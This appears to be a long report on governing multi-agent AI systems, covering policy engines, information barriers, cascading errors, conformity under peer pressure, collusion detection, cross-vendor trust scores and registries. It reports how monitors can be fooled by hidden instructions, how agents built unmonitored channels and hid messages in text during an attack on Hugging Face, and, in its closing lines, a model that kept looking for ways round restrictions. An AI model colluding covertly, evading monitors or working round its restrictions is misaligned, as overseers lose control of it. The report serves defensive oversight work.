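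The paper does not measure the overhead, but a rough calculation shows how it grows with the number of actions. Suppose each action needs three statements, obtained one after another at 0.2 seconds each. For 100 payments a day, the total delay is one minute. For 1,000,000 routine actions a day, the agents would need 3,000,000 statements and wait a combined 167 hours or so. Requesting the statements at the same time would reduce the delay but not the number of statements. Salfeld-Nebgen thinks the overhead is reasonable for high-stakes actions but may not be for routine ones. A company could require attestation for payments and software releases and use ordinary rules for reading files.

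### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

Fixed rules give the same answer whenever an auditor replays them with the same inputs, but they may miss signs of fraud that nobody wrote a rule for. A language model acting as a judge could read an invoice and earlier emails and notice that the supplier's style had changed. But it might give a different answer on a second reading, and its developer may have replaced it by the time of an audit.

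A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Microsoft notes that the instructions in a prompt share a stream of text with retrieved content, some of which an attacker may control. The same is true of a judge that reads the fraudster's invoice. Suppose 10 per cent of attacks using hidden instructions fool the agent and 10 per cent fool the judge. If the errors are independent, 1 per cent of attacks fool both. If the same attacks fool both, the figure is 10 per cent and the judge adds no protection.

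ACS lets a company combine the two methods much as Kaptein and colleagues suggest, with a fixed policy that uses a model's judgment as one of its inputs. To replay the decision, the company has to save that judgment, but ACS's default telemetry leaves it out, along with tool arguments, secrets and personal data. A company that kept only this telemetry could not replay the payment decision, so it would need a separate, protected store for the missing inputs.

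The company also has to decide whether a judge may overrule the fixed rules. If it added a judge to AgentBound as a fourth authority, the judge could change "permit" to "review" but not the reverse, so an attacker who fooled the judge still could not release a forbidden payment. But the judge also could not correct the rules' false alarms. QuadSentinel does let a model overrule its logical check. Yang and colleagues found that a second model's review of proposed blocks removed most false alarms but let some harmful cases through. That trade-off might be acceptable for web searches, but probably not for payments the company can't reverse.

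## Which warning signs appear only when several agents interact?

Some violations don't show up in any single agent's execution path. Two agents can each follow their own rules and still combine information that a bank must keep separate. A group of agents can also repeat one agent's mistake until it looks like independent confirmation. To detect such problems, the policy engine must record facts about all the agents in its shared governance state or measure how the agents affect one another.

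### A breach that neither path reveals

Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution with an advisory agent, which works on confidential deals, and a trading agent. An information barrier separates the two, so that nobody trades on knowledge of a deal before it becomes public. Suppose the advisory agent is working on a takeover, and the engine only records what happens:

| Step | Event | New entry in the shared governance state |
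|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trading agent reads the bank's recent orders for the target company's shares | Trading agent has trading-side data |
| 2 | The advisory agent reads the confidential takeover file | Advisory agent has deal-side data |
| 3 | The advisory agent asks the trading agent to summarise recent trading in the shares | Advisory agent has delegated a task to the trading agent |
| 4 | The trading agent sends back a summary | Advisory agent has data from both sides |

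The trading agent's path contains a permitted read and an answer to a request, but doesn't show that the advisory agent had read the takeover file. The advisory agent's path contains a permitted read, a request and a summary, but not the orders on which the trading agent based the summary. Yet after step 4, the advisory agent holds information from both sides of the barrier. The request in step 3 may also have revealed to the trading agent that something is happening at the target company.

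With the shared state, the engine can apply the information-barrier rule at step 3. It blocks the advisory agent's request because the agent already has a deal-side entry and the request would go to the trading side.

A fixed ban on requests from the advisory agent to the trading agent would also prevent this breach. But if both departments use a third agent to draw charts, that agent needs to accept work from both, and banning requests to it would stop harmless ones too. The engine can distinguish a harmless request from a breach only if it has a record of what data the agents involved have accessed.

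The shared state has to be up to date when the engine checks it. In Kyvvu's engine, copies of the state can differ briefly while an update spreads. If an update takes a fifth of a second and the advisory agent sends its request a tenth of a second after reading the file, the engine may check an old copy and allow the request. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may miss violations when many agents work at once. For the most sensitive barriers, every check may need to use the latest state, which would slow the agents down.

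Rules about sequences can also miss violations that involve several agents. Wang and colleagues designed MI9 to track each sequence rule separately for each agent. If one agent analyses a trade and another executes it without the required independent approval, neither agent's record contains the full sequence. MI9's telemetry includes messages between agents, so a company could track the rule by task instead.

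### Six ways in which a group can fail

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, identify six types of failure among agents that a single organisation controls. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with government support. The examples below are hypothetical cases from the report:

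| Failure | Example | Measurable signal | Evidence for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents buy materials and book trucks for the larger number | How many later agents repeat or rely on the error | Experiments with planted errors and attacks |
| Miscommunication | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that power is back to normal | How often agents ignore requests or fail to ask about ambiguous terms | Proposed |
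| Monoculture (agents with the same weaknesses) | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss a new scheme | Unusually uniform answers, especially on new kinds of case | Proposed as a warning sign |
| Conformity | Agents planning a product launch adopt the first agent's idea without questioning it | How often an agent changes its answer after seeing the others' | Experiments with multiple-choice questions |
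| Poor prediction of other agents | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices so much that demand collapses | How often an agent correctly predicts what another will do next | Proposed as a warning sign |
| Conflicting goals | A purchasing agent splits orders into parts of $9,999 to stay below an approval limit | Share of orders just below the limit | Proposed |

Reid and colleagues offer their measurements as a toolkit for analysing a system, not as alarms with known error rates. Some would be hard to use while agents are working. For example, an agent could make the same mistake as its peers in different words, so a measure of text similarity would make the group look more diverse than it is.

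Companies could also count simpler things, such as messages per completed task. A sudden rise might mean that two agents are stuck in a loop. Delegation depth, the number of handovers between the original request and the agent that acts on it, is equally easy to log. If every agent may create three subagents, four levels of delegation can produce 120 subagents (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). A limit on depth would prevent this. It is much less clear whether unusual depth or message volume predicts harm, since a difficult but legitimate task could raise both.

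### When five reviewers make the same mistake

Companies often add reviewers in the hope that one agent will catch another's errors. Suppose five agents independently review a payment, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five reviewers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time. But if all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the four extra reviewers add cost without reducing errors.

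Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of each reviewer's errors come from a blind spot that all five share, and the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong about 5.1 per cent of the time. Voting removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so adding more reviewers of the same kind could not bring the error rate below 5 per cent.

Five independent reviewers with these error rates would all agree on about 59 per cent of payments. A much higher rate could mean that the reviewers share a blind spot or that most payments are easy to judge. Test cases with known answers give better evidence of a shared blind spot. Two independent reviewers should both be wrong in about 10 of 1,000 cases, compared with about 53 for those in the half-shared example. The company should count these joint errors separately for easy and difficult cases, because reviewers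 can fail together on difficult cases even if their designs share no flaw.

Using different models may reduce shared errors, but Reid and colleagues point out that models from different developers often have overlapping training data and similar designs.

### How agreement can break a calibrated threshold

Agents that would have been right alone can become wrong after reading each other's answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how this affects a conformal threshold, which should keep errors at a chosen rate. They used multiple-choice questions about science from ARC-Challenge and about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The four main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

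For each question, the software keeps every answer to which the model assigns at least a minimum probability. Hu and Su chose this minimum while the models worked alone, so that coverage, the share of questions for which the software kept the right answer, was 90 per cent. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 74 per cent.

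Coverage rose to about 94 per cent when the other agents disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer. The damage therefore came from unanimous error, not from the presence of other agents. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to about 70 per cent.

The paper gives a numerical example of this. Suppose the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.42, and a model working alone assigns the right answer 0.55. After the model reads the conversation, the right answer drops to 0.25 and a wrong one rises to 0.70, so the software keeps only the wrong answer. A system that asks a person for help only when several answers remain would then act on the wrong answer without asking.

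One standard correction for distribution shift reweights the calibration cases to match the new inputs. If medical questions made up 10 per cent of calibration cases but 30 per cent of new ones, each medical case would count three times as much when the software set its threshold. In Hu and Su's experiment, the probability the model assigned to the right answer changed but the questions didn't, so every case had a weight of 1 and the threshold stayed the same.

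A company could treat the conversation as part of the input, but to calculate the weights it would need to know how likely each conversation was in operation. An attacker could switch to a different conversation after the company had estimated these probabilities.

Hu and Su also examined other remedies:

| Remedy | Effect with unanimous wrong peers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Set a separate threshold for each model | Coverage of 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma | Three of the four models still miss the target |
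| Aim for 95% coverage instead of 90% | Coverage of about 86% | The combined models keep an average of 3.3 of the four answers, compared with 2.4 at the 90% target |
| Calibrate with misleading peers present | Coverage returns to 90% | The system acts without human help on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under normal conditions |

Calibration with misleading peers works by keeping more answers, so it doesn't make the models better at resisting pressure. The company also has to know in advance which cases will involve such pressure, and if it knew that, it could remove the misleading messages instead.

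An attacker can do more damage by targeting the questions the models are least confident about. When Hu and Su simulated an attack on the 10 per cent of questions with the lowest confidence, coverage for those questions fell from 92 to 52 per cent. Overall coverage fell only from 90 to 86 per cent, so a company that monitored the average might notice little change.

The most practical recommendation is to stress-test each candidate model before deployment. The test shows the model unanimous wrong answers and measures how often it abandons a correct one. Qwen2.5-7B did so on about 76 per cent of questions and Gemma on 16 per cent. This rate ranked the models' vulnerability much better than their confidence did. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident when working alone, but its coverage fell to 63 per cent under pressure.

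During operation, a company could ask each agent for an answer before it sees the others' answers, and log any later change. When an agent changes its answer in an important case, the company could send the case to a person. This requires an extra call to the model, and some changes will be corrections, since coverage was higher when peers were correct. Hu and Su leave methods for detecting pressure to future work. Their experiment used invented conversations and fairly small models, so the 16-point fall is not an estimate for the agents that companies use today.

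### Following an error through the group

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how one false statement spreads when agents build on each other's work. The researchers added an outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. They tested six frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems). In five, the error reached every agent, including in systems where one agent's job was to review the work.

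In frameworks where a supervisor coordinates several workers, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In both LangGraph and CrewAI, an error that began with the supervisor reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into checking what a supervisor accepts than into checking each worker.

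Xie and colleagues also give a condition for a small error to grow:

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from another agent in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the links between agents can feed an error back into the group. For five agents that all read each other's output, ρ is 4. In the decentralised test, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. This makes βρ 1.48, about 60 times δ, so the error should spread quickly.

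This condition is a poor warning for a one-way chain of agents. Such a chain has no feedback, so ρ is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, but the first agent's error can still pass all the way to the last. A company would also need to count the agents that have adopted the error.

Agents can also correct a wrong message instead of repeating it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore models the effects of right and wrong messages separately. Across three arrangements of agents, information about their interactions generally improved predictions of later errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how each agent responds to errors and combining these measurements along the links between agents to predict how vulnerable the whole system is.

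Xie and colleagues keep a shared record of claims to stop an error from spreading. Software splits every message into claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns contradictory ones to the sender for correction. It can check an uncertain claim against outside evidence or pass it on with a warning. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. But if the software confirms a false claim, it will treat that claim as evidence against true ones.

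### Detecting a cascade from patterns of influence

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of influence between agents to detect attacks that spread through a group. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this for messages, shared memory, tool outputs and the execution of actions.

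CASPIAN puts the results in a matrix with a row and a column for each agent, and calculates its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The first warning requires λ₁, the sum λ₁ + λ₂ and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ all to rise. For example, all three rise if λ₁ goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.3 to 0.6, because the sum then goes from 1.3 to 1.8 and the ratio from 0.3 to 0.5. A rising ratio suggests that influence is spreading through the group in several connected ways and may persist.

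CASPIAN then looks for confirmation, such as a route through the group on which every link is strong. Another condition, called a phase shift, requires the relative change in the ratio to exceed its absolute change (about 0.67 and 0.2 in the example). But the ratio can't be more than 1, so any rise almost always meets this condition. As the paper defines it, the condition therefore adds nothing to the first warning.

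The tests used 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, 558 of them with attacks. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each scenario in four frameworks, with GPT-5.4 as the language model. The table shows results for the AutoGen framework when each method wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless runs:

| Method | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| BlindGuard, another graph-based detector | 64.5% | 52.1% |
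| Language model that reads the last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Language model that reads the whole record afterwards | 71.3% | – |

CASPIAN clearly did better here, and it added less than 1 per cent to the running time. The results for another framework, LLM Debate, are harder to interpret because the paper gives an overall detection rate of 84.2 per cent, but rates between 71.8 and 76.1 per cent for the separate types of attack. An overall rate on the same runs should fall within that range. Even the lower figures would put CASPIAN ahead of the other methods, though by a smaller margin.

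With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and an attack in one run in 1,000, CASPIAN would raise about 58 false alarms for each correct one. Its measure of "causal influence" is based on prediction, so two agents that respond to the same poisoned document might appear to influence each other. It is designed to detect spread, so it might miss five agents that independently make the same mistake.

### Collusion outside the monitored channels

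Agents that secretly coordinate may leave little for an interaction graph to measure. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents built their own communication channels, which nobody was monitoring. Agents could also hide messages inside ordinary text. In the paper's tests, judges based on strong Claude models could not detect this kind of collusion from transcripts unless they had seen examples of the hiding method.

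The paper instead suggests using probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of collusion. Probes developed on agents that were told to collude worked only partly in other settings, so they may miss collusion that arises without instructions. Using probes also requires access to the model's internals, which a company usually lacks when it rents the model from a developer.

False alarms are a particular concern because honest agents coordinate too. The tests in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) include harmless groups that resemble colluders. Some coordinate honestly in private, some refuse instructions to collude, and others openly state a preference. Without them, a monitor could score well by detecting any private conversation. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, suggests looking at agents' conflicting objectives, their attempts to persuade others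 and their position in the network.

A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyses records from a real incident and reports that every unexplained zero in its results came from a software bug. Companies could test for this by planting a known exchange between two agents and checking whether the monitor finds it.

### Passing restrictions along a delegation chain

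If restrictions apply to only one agent, another can do the forbidden work for it. Suppose the advisory agent has read the takeover file and so may not send email outside the bank. It asks a formatting agent to turn its notes into a chart and email it to a client. The formatting agent has not opened any confidential files, so a rule based only on its own path would allow the email.

The request and the answer should therefore both carry the advisory agent's highest sensitivity level and any barrier tags. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the sensitivity level and tags from a subagent's path should pass back to the agent that delegated the task. They leave open what else should pass back, including whether a subagent's violation should count against the agent that delegated to it. If a score of 0.1 counted in full for both agents, one event would use 0.2 of the company's risk budget.

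Delegation should never increase an agent's permissions. MI9 checks each delegation against its list of permitted grants and records the chain of delegations. When a limit applies to a total, agents also need a shared count. If an agent with a payment limit of $20,000 creates three subagents and each receives its own copy of the limit, the subagents can spend $60,000 between them. The engine can prevent this by deducting all their payments from the original $20,000.

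Restrictions can spread too widely, however. If the formatting agent works for both departments and keeps every tag it receives, it will soon carry tags from both sides of the barrier, and the engine will block everything the agent does. A company could instead attach the tags to each task and its data, and start the agent with an empty memory each time. If the agent keeps memories between tasks, it has to keep their tags too. This is easier when one company controls every agent in the chain.

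### Stopping the right agents

A company that responds to an alarm by stopping everything connected to the suspected agent will also stop agents that are working properly. If each agent passes its work to three others, stopping every agent within two handovers could halt 12 others besides the suspect. If the company stops only the suspect, agents that have already accepted its error can continue to spread it.

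CASPIAN correctly identified the agent where an attack began in 86 per cent of cases at best. Even at that rate, a company that automatically stopped the agent CASPIAN identified would stop the wrong one in about one attack in seven. CASPIAN correctly identified the "bridge", the agent that passes the most influence on to others, in 65 to 73 per cent of cases. These figures cover only real attacks, so false alarms would cause further unnecessary stops.

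It would often be better to hold the suspicious message and any irreversible actions that depend on it while the agents continue with other work. In the example of the misread sales chart, the company could pause the orders for 105,000 units and still let the purchasing agent buy materials for other products. The claim record that Xie and colleagues propose would help the company find the affected orders, because it stores each claim's source and the other claims that depend on it.

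If an agent is copying data for an attacker, the company should still cut off its tools immediately, even if it might stop the wrong one. If the problem is a blind spot in a model that all the agents use, replacing one agent with another copy will not help, and the company needs a different model or a person to review the affected cases.

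## How can agents from different organisations be governed together?

A company can apply the controls described so far to its own agents, but it can't inspect or stop an agent that belongs to a supplier. Organisations whose agents deal with each other therefore have to agree on who identifies the agents, who keeps the records and who may halt a transaction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines how control weakens as agents move from one company to a shared marketplace and then to the open internet. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a way for telecom suppliers to warn each other about faulty tools.

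### Three settings

Reid and colleagues wrote their report at the Gradient Institute, with funding from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It follows their 2025 work on failures among agents that one organisation controls. They distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in an interaction:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer's own agents pass claims to each other.
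- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or which a platform such as a marketplace sets for them.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on the public internet with no shared authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

A company can start dealing with an agent it doesn't govern and not notice. For example, it may build a customer service agent for human customers, one of whom then sends an agent instead.

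The report follows four governance practices through the three settings:

| Practice | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: tracing an outcome to the agents and people responsible | The company can join up its own logs | Each organisation holds only part of the record | An agent may have no identity that anyone can verify |
| Authorisation: ensuring that an agent acts with someone's permission | The company can withdraw permission and reverse many mistakes | A mistake may commit another organisation, and neither can undo it alone | Copies of an agent might keep running with nobody able to stop them all |
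| Oversight: letting people understand and interrupt what agents do | Staff can see everything, but there may be too much to read | No participant can see patterns across the whole group | Agents may drift into forms of communication that people can't read |
| Evaluation: establishing that the system is fit for its purpose | The company can test all the agents together | A realistic test needs the other organisations to take part | The other agents are unknown, may hide abilities and keep changing |

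There is less evidence for the columns further to the right of the table. Companies can already keep logs and limit permissions, but runaway copies and unreadable languages are mostly theoretical concerns. Even the middle column is partly a forecast, since Reid and colleagues consulted companies and found that few deliberately connect several agents. In one of their examples, agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers. For each risk, their report lists possible controls and who could apply them, but does not measure how well the controls work.

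### One purchase, four questions

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent buys server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier also has an agent. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. During the negotiations, which take several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000, say $14,000.

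If both agents belonged to the same company, as when one department buys servers from another, staff could read both logs, cancel the order and move the money back. In the marketplace, each step needs someone else's cooperation.

The buyer's log shows that the limit changed on Tuesday and that the agent accepted the offer on Thursday, while the seller's log shows only an accepted offer. Neither company can read the other's log, so neither can reconstruct the whole event. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace keep a shared log in which each company signs the records of its own agent's actions.

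**Who can stop the transaction?** The buyer can stop it until its agent accepts the offer, so the agent should check its limit again just before accepting. The marketplace can add a check by requiring both agents to state the terms in a fixed format, which would also catch some misunderstandings about words. If the seller's "price" of $9,500 excludes a 10 per cent tax, the buyer will owe $10,450 and exceed its $10,000 limit even if its agent applied the limit correctly.

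The marketplace can also delay the final settlement to give people time to object. This would have helped the buyer here, but it would let a buyer keep looking for a lower price at the seller's expense. A fee for late cancellation would discourage that.

**Who identifies the agents?** The marketplace can link each agent to a company before letting it trade. Payment firms have begun to offer something similar. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

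**Who is responsible for the error?** The buyer's staff entered the wrong limit, and whoever built the agent let it rely on an old one. The seller did nothing wrong, so the buyer probably has the weaker case, though that depends on the marketplace's rules. Reid and colleagues want participants to agree on a dispute process in advance, because otherwise each side can insist that its agent acted correctly. They also want a named party to be responsible for each agent, since nobody can dismiss an agent or hold it liable.

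On the open internet, none of these four questions has a dependable answer. There may be no shared log, no delay before settlement and no dispute process. A seller that takes the money and delivers nothing can return under a new name. A seller could also create 50 identities and have them praise each other. Reid and colleagues describe such an attack and cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is nearly 90 agents per person, so the number of favourable reviews from agents would be a poor measure of how many people were satisfied.

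A company can respond by giving its agent very few powers on the open internet. An agent that only answers questions about a catalogue can't commit anyone to $14,000. If the agent has to buy from strangers, Reid and colleagues recommend that it treat every other agent as possibly hostile and trade only through infrastructure the company trusts.

### A trust score that suppliers can share

Telecom networks often combine software from several vendors. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an agent from Vendor A manages a network using a tool from Vendor B that recommends antenna settings. After a faulty update, the tool's recommendations begin to drift. Vendor B notices and restricts the tool in its own systems, but Vendor A doesn't know and keeps using it.

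Sharma and colleagues at Ericsson, a telecom vendor, proposed in July 2026 that each vendor keep a record of its tools in a standard format that other vendors could query. The format would extend the one that 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, already uses to manage network equipment. When a tool's status got worse, the vendors that used it would receive a warning.

Each tool has a trust score from 0 to 100, where 100 is best:

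score = 100 − Σ (weight × penalty)

In the example, the drifting recommendations get a penalty of 60 with a weight of 0.3, which lowers the score by 18 points. Worse network performance lowers it by another 0.25 × 40, or 10 points, and an unusual event lowers it by 0.2 × 15, or 3. The score falls from 100 to 69.

The score helps determine the tool's state, and the state determines what the tool may do. The default limits are:

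| State | When a tool enters it | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Score of at least 80 and 14 days without an anomaly, for a tool returning from Monitored | Everything it normally does |
| Monitored | Score below 70 | Everything, under closer monitoring |
| Restricted | Score below 50, after at least 24 hours in Monitored | Read data, but change nothing |
| Revoked | Score below 20, after at least 4 hours in Restricted | Nothing |

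The gap between 70 and 80 prevents a tool from switching back and forth between Trusted and Monitored whenever its score changes by a point or two. (A new tool starts in a separate learning state for at least seven days.)

A tool moves down only one state at a time, however far its score falls. This gives staff time to check whether a brief fault caused the drop, but it is risky in an attack. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool and its score drops from 90 to 10, the tool becomes Monitored and can keep changing network settings for another 24 hours. It can't reach Revoked for at least 28 hours. A new tool that commits a critical violation goes straight to Revoked, so the proposal is more lenient towards trusted tools, even though they can do the most damage.

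The network's operator can avoid the delay by changing the limits, and other vendors can avoid it by dropping a tool as soon as they receive the first warning. In the example, Vendor A's agent drops the tool at that point and returns to its own settings.

### How one fault affects other tools

A tool that relies on a faulty tool may produce bad results too, so Sharma and colleagues lower its score as well. The penalty halves with each step away from the fault:

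penalty = P × 0.5^h

P is the original penalty and h is the number of steps. By default, the effect ends after three steps. In the paper's example, P is the 18-point penalty for drifting recommendations. A second tool, which uses those recommendations to divide up network capacity, loses 18 × 0.5 = 9 points, so its score falls from 95 to 86 and it stays Trusted.

Suppose three more tools follow in a chain, each relying on the one before:

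| Steps from the fault | Penalty | Score before | Score after | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 95 | 86 | Trusted |
| 2 | 4.5 | 73 | 68.5 | Monitored |
| 3 | 2.25 | 90 | 87.75 | Trusted |
| 4 | 0 | 90 | 90 | Trusted |

The tool at the second step becomes Monitored although nobody has seen it do anything wrong. Its change of state doesn't set off another round of penalties, so the cascade always ends.

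It is unclear which penalty should count as P. The faulty tool had lost 31 points by the time it became Monitored, including only 3 from the event that took it below 70. The second tool would lose 15.5 points if P were 31, but 1.5 if P were 3. Vendors would have to agree on which to use before they could expect their scores to match.

The rule also measures only distance, so a tool that copies a faulty recommendation without checking it gets the same penalty as one that uses it as a minor input. Weighting each link by how much one tool relies on another would be more accurate, but vendors would have to estimate and disclose those weights.

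In a simulation with known faults, the cascade restricted 91.7 per cent of the affected tools, but 31.7 per cent of the tools it restricted were unaffected. Sharma and colleagues consider this acceptable because a wrongly restricted tool resumes full operation at its next clean evaluation. But under their own rules, a tool normally needs an operator's approval to leave Restricted and then 14 days without an anomaly to become Trusted again. A false alarm could therefore leave a vendor's tool without full trust for at least two weeks.

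### Warning others without revealing too much

Organisations need to share enough information to prevent harm, but that information can also reveal how they do business. In the hardware purchase, the seller needs to know that the buyer's agent has authority to pay $14,000. If the seller learned that the agent's limit was $20,000, it could hold out for a higher price.

Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that confirm a single fact, such as that a buyer has enough money, without revealing the balance. But the seller could still work out how much the buyer can spend by asking repeatedly about different amounts. If the seller knows the figure is between $0 and $20,000, eleven yes-or-no answers are enough to find it to within about $10. The buyer's system should therefore provide a proof only for the final offer.

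Fraud detection may be an easier case because organisations can share patterns of fraud without sharing the customer records behind them. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection this way.

The telecom warnings would reveal more, because each one lists the affected agents and services as well as the tool's old and new states. Any vendor that subscribed to warnings about a rival's tool might learn which competitors relied on that tool. A safer design would send every subscriber the tool's new state and tell each vendor separately which of its own services were affected.

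Investigators will sometimes need full records. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They want the format to include privacy rules from the start on what organisations log, who may see it and how long they keep it. In the disputed purchase, for example, the marketplace could open the two companies' records of that negotiation to an arbitrator and keep the rest closed.

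### Scores that don't match and reports that aren't true

A score means little to another organisation unless both calculate it in the same way. A score of 80 is high risk on the KYA scale, where higher numbers mean more risk, but in the telecom proposal it is enough for a tool to be Trusted. Operators using the telecom proposal may also set their own limits. A trusted tool whose score fell to 65 would become Monitored under the default limits. It would stay Trusted under the looser limits suggested for less important services, and could eventually become Restricted under the stricter ones for safety-critical services.

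Sharma and colleagues therefore want vendors to act on a tool's state and treat the score as background. "Restricted" always means the tool may not change anything. This fixed meaning makes warnings easier to use, but the state doesn't show how strong the evidence was, so a cautious vendor's "Restricted" might reflect the same behaviour as a lenient vendor's "Trusted".

Reports can also be dishonest, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have an incentive to exaggerate faults in rivals' tools and play down faults in their own. According to the paper, one event can lower a tool's score by up to 30 points under the default weights. If the system accepted a false report that carried the full penalty, a rival's tool with a score of 95 would fall to 65 and become Monitored, and tools that relied on it directly would lose 15 points each.

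Vendors may find it easier to play down a fault, because each assesses its own tools. The proposal relies on logs and performance data to expose dishonest vendors afterwards, and leaves the use of signed evidence and outside auditors to later work. A minimum safeguard would be to lower a score only when the report includes measurements that the accused vendor can see and challenge. For urgent reports, the system could warn other vendors immediately but wait for confirmation before applying the penalty to dependent tools.

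A system that discourages false accusations too strongly could also deter honest negative reports. According to Reid and colleagues, reputation systems need to encourage such reports because language models that summarise agents' reputations tend to give praise more weight than criticism.

### A central registry or separate agreements?

Organisations could exchange warnings through a central registry that lists agents or tools and their current status, or through a separate agreement with each partner. The telecom proposal falls between these two options, because the vendors would share a format but keep their own records.

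The main argument for a common system is that it needs fewer connections when many organisations take part. Linking every pair of n organisations separately takes n(n − 1)/2 links, while a common system takes one connection per organisation. Three organisations need three either way, but five need 10 separate links or 5 connections to a common system, and 20 need 190 or 20.

The telecom simulation adds little to this argument. On average, 7.71 services were affected when vendors had no trust system, 3.82 when each monitored only its own tools, 3.24 with separate links between vendors, and 3.01 with the common standard. But Sharma and colleagues assumed that warnings took about half a second over separate links and 55 milliseconds under the standard. When they slowed the standard's warnings to half a second, its average rose to 3.22, almost the same as for separate links.

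The figures are also hard to interpret. They are supposed to be the number of calls agents make to a faulty tool before a warning arrives. At the simulated rate of two calls a minute, the average three-hour delay without a trust system should allow about 360 calls, not 7.71, and a 55-millisecond delay should allow almost none.

A central registry can also withdraw a compromised agent's credentials in one place and show that 50 apparently independent agents belong to one company. If it receives transaction data, it can detect patterns that no participant would see alone, such as several sellers' agents raising prices together.

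Separate agreements suit organisations with only a few partners. A hospital and its main supplier, for example, could sign a confidentiality contract and share detailed logs that neither would put in a registry open to competitors. If one agreement fails, the others still work. But newcomers have to negotiate with each partner, and a warning reaches only the organisations connected by an agreement.

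A central registry gives its operator considerable power. The operator can see who deals with whom, and it can put a firm out of business by removing its agents. If it also set the limits in the telecom scheme, it could raise the limit for Restricted from 50 to 70. A monitored tool with a score of 65 would then immediately be stopped from making changes, because a change of limits skips the waiting times. The temptation to abuse this power would be greatest if the operator also sold competing tools. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for some automatic halts secret so that agents can't learn to avoid them, but secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect.

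The open internet has no widely trusted registry for agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. An issuer for agents would also need a way to tell everyone when it had withdrawn an identity. Short-lived identities reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

A small registry might provide most of the benefit with less power to abuse. It would record only who is responsible for each agent and whether the agent's credentials are still valid. The organisations would keep their own prices, logs and details of faults, and share them under separate agreements or in a dispute. The registry could suspend an agent at once in an emergency, but it should have to give its reasons and let someone who doesn't compete with the agent's owner review the decision within days.

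## What have deployed agents shown about runtime monitoring?

The most detailed evidence about monitoring real agents comes from OpenAI, which published several accounts between July and November 2026 of its own agents' misbehaviour. In one case, a small, monitored trial revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. In another, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack about a week after it ended. Both cases happened inside OpenAI, so they are weaker evidence about the agents its customers use.

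### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited internal use of it, under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

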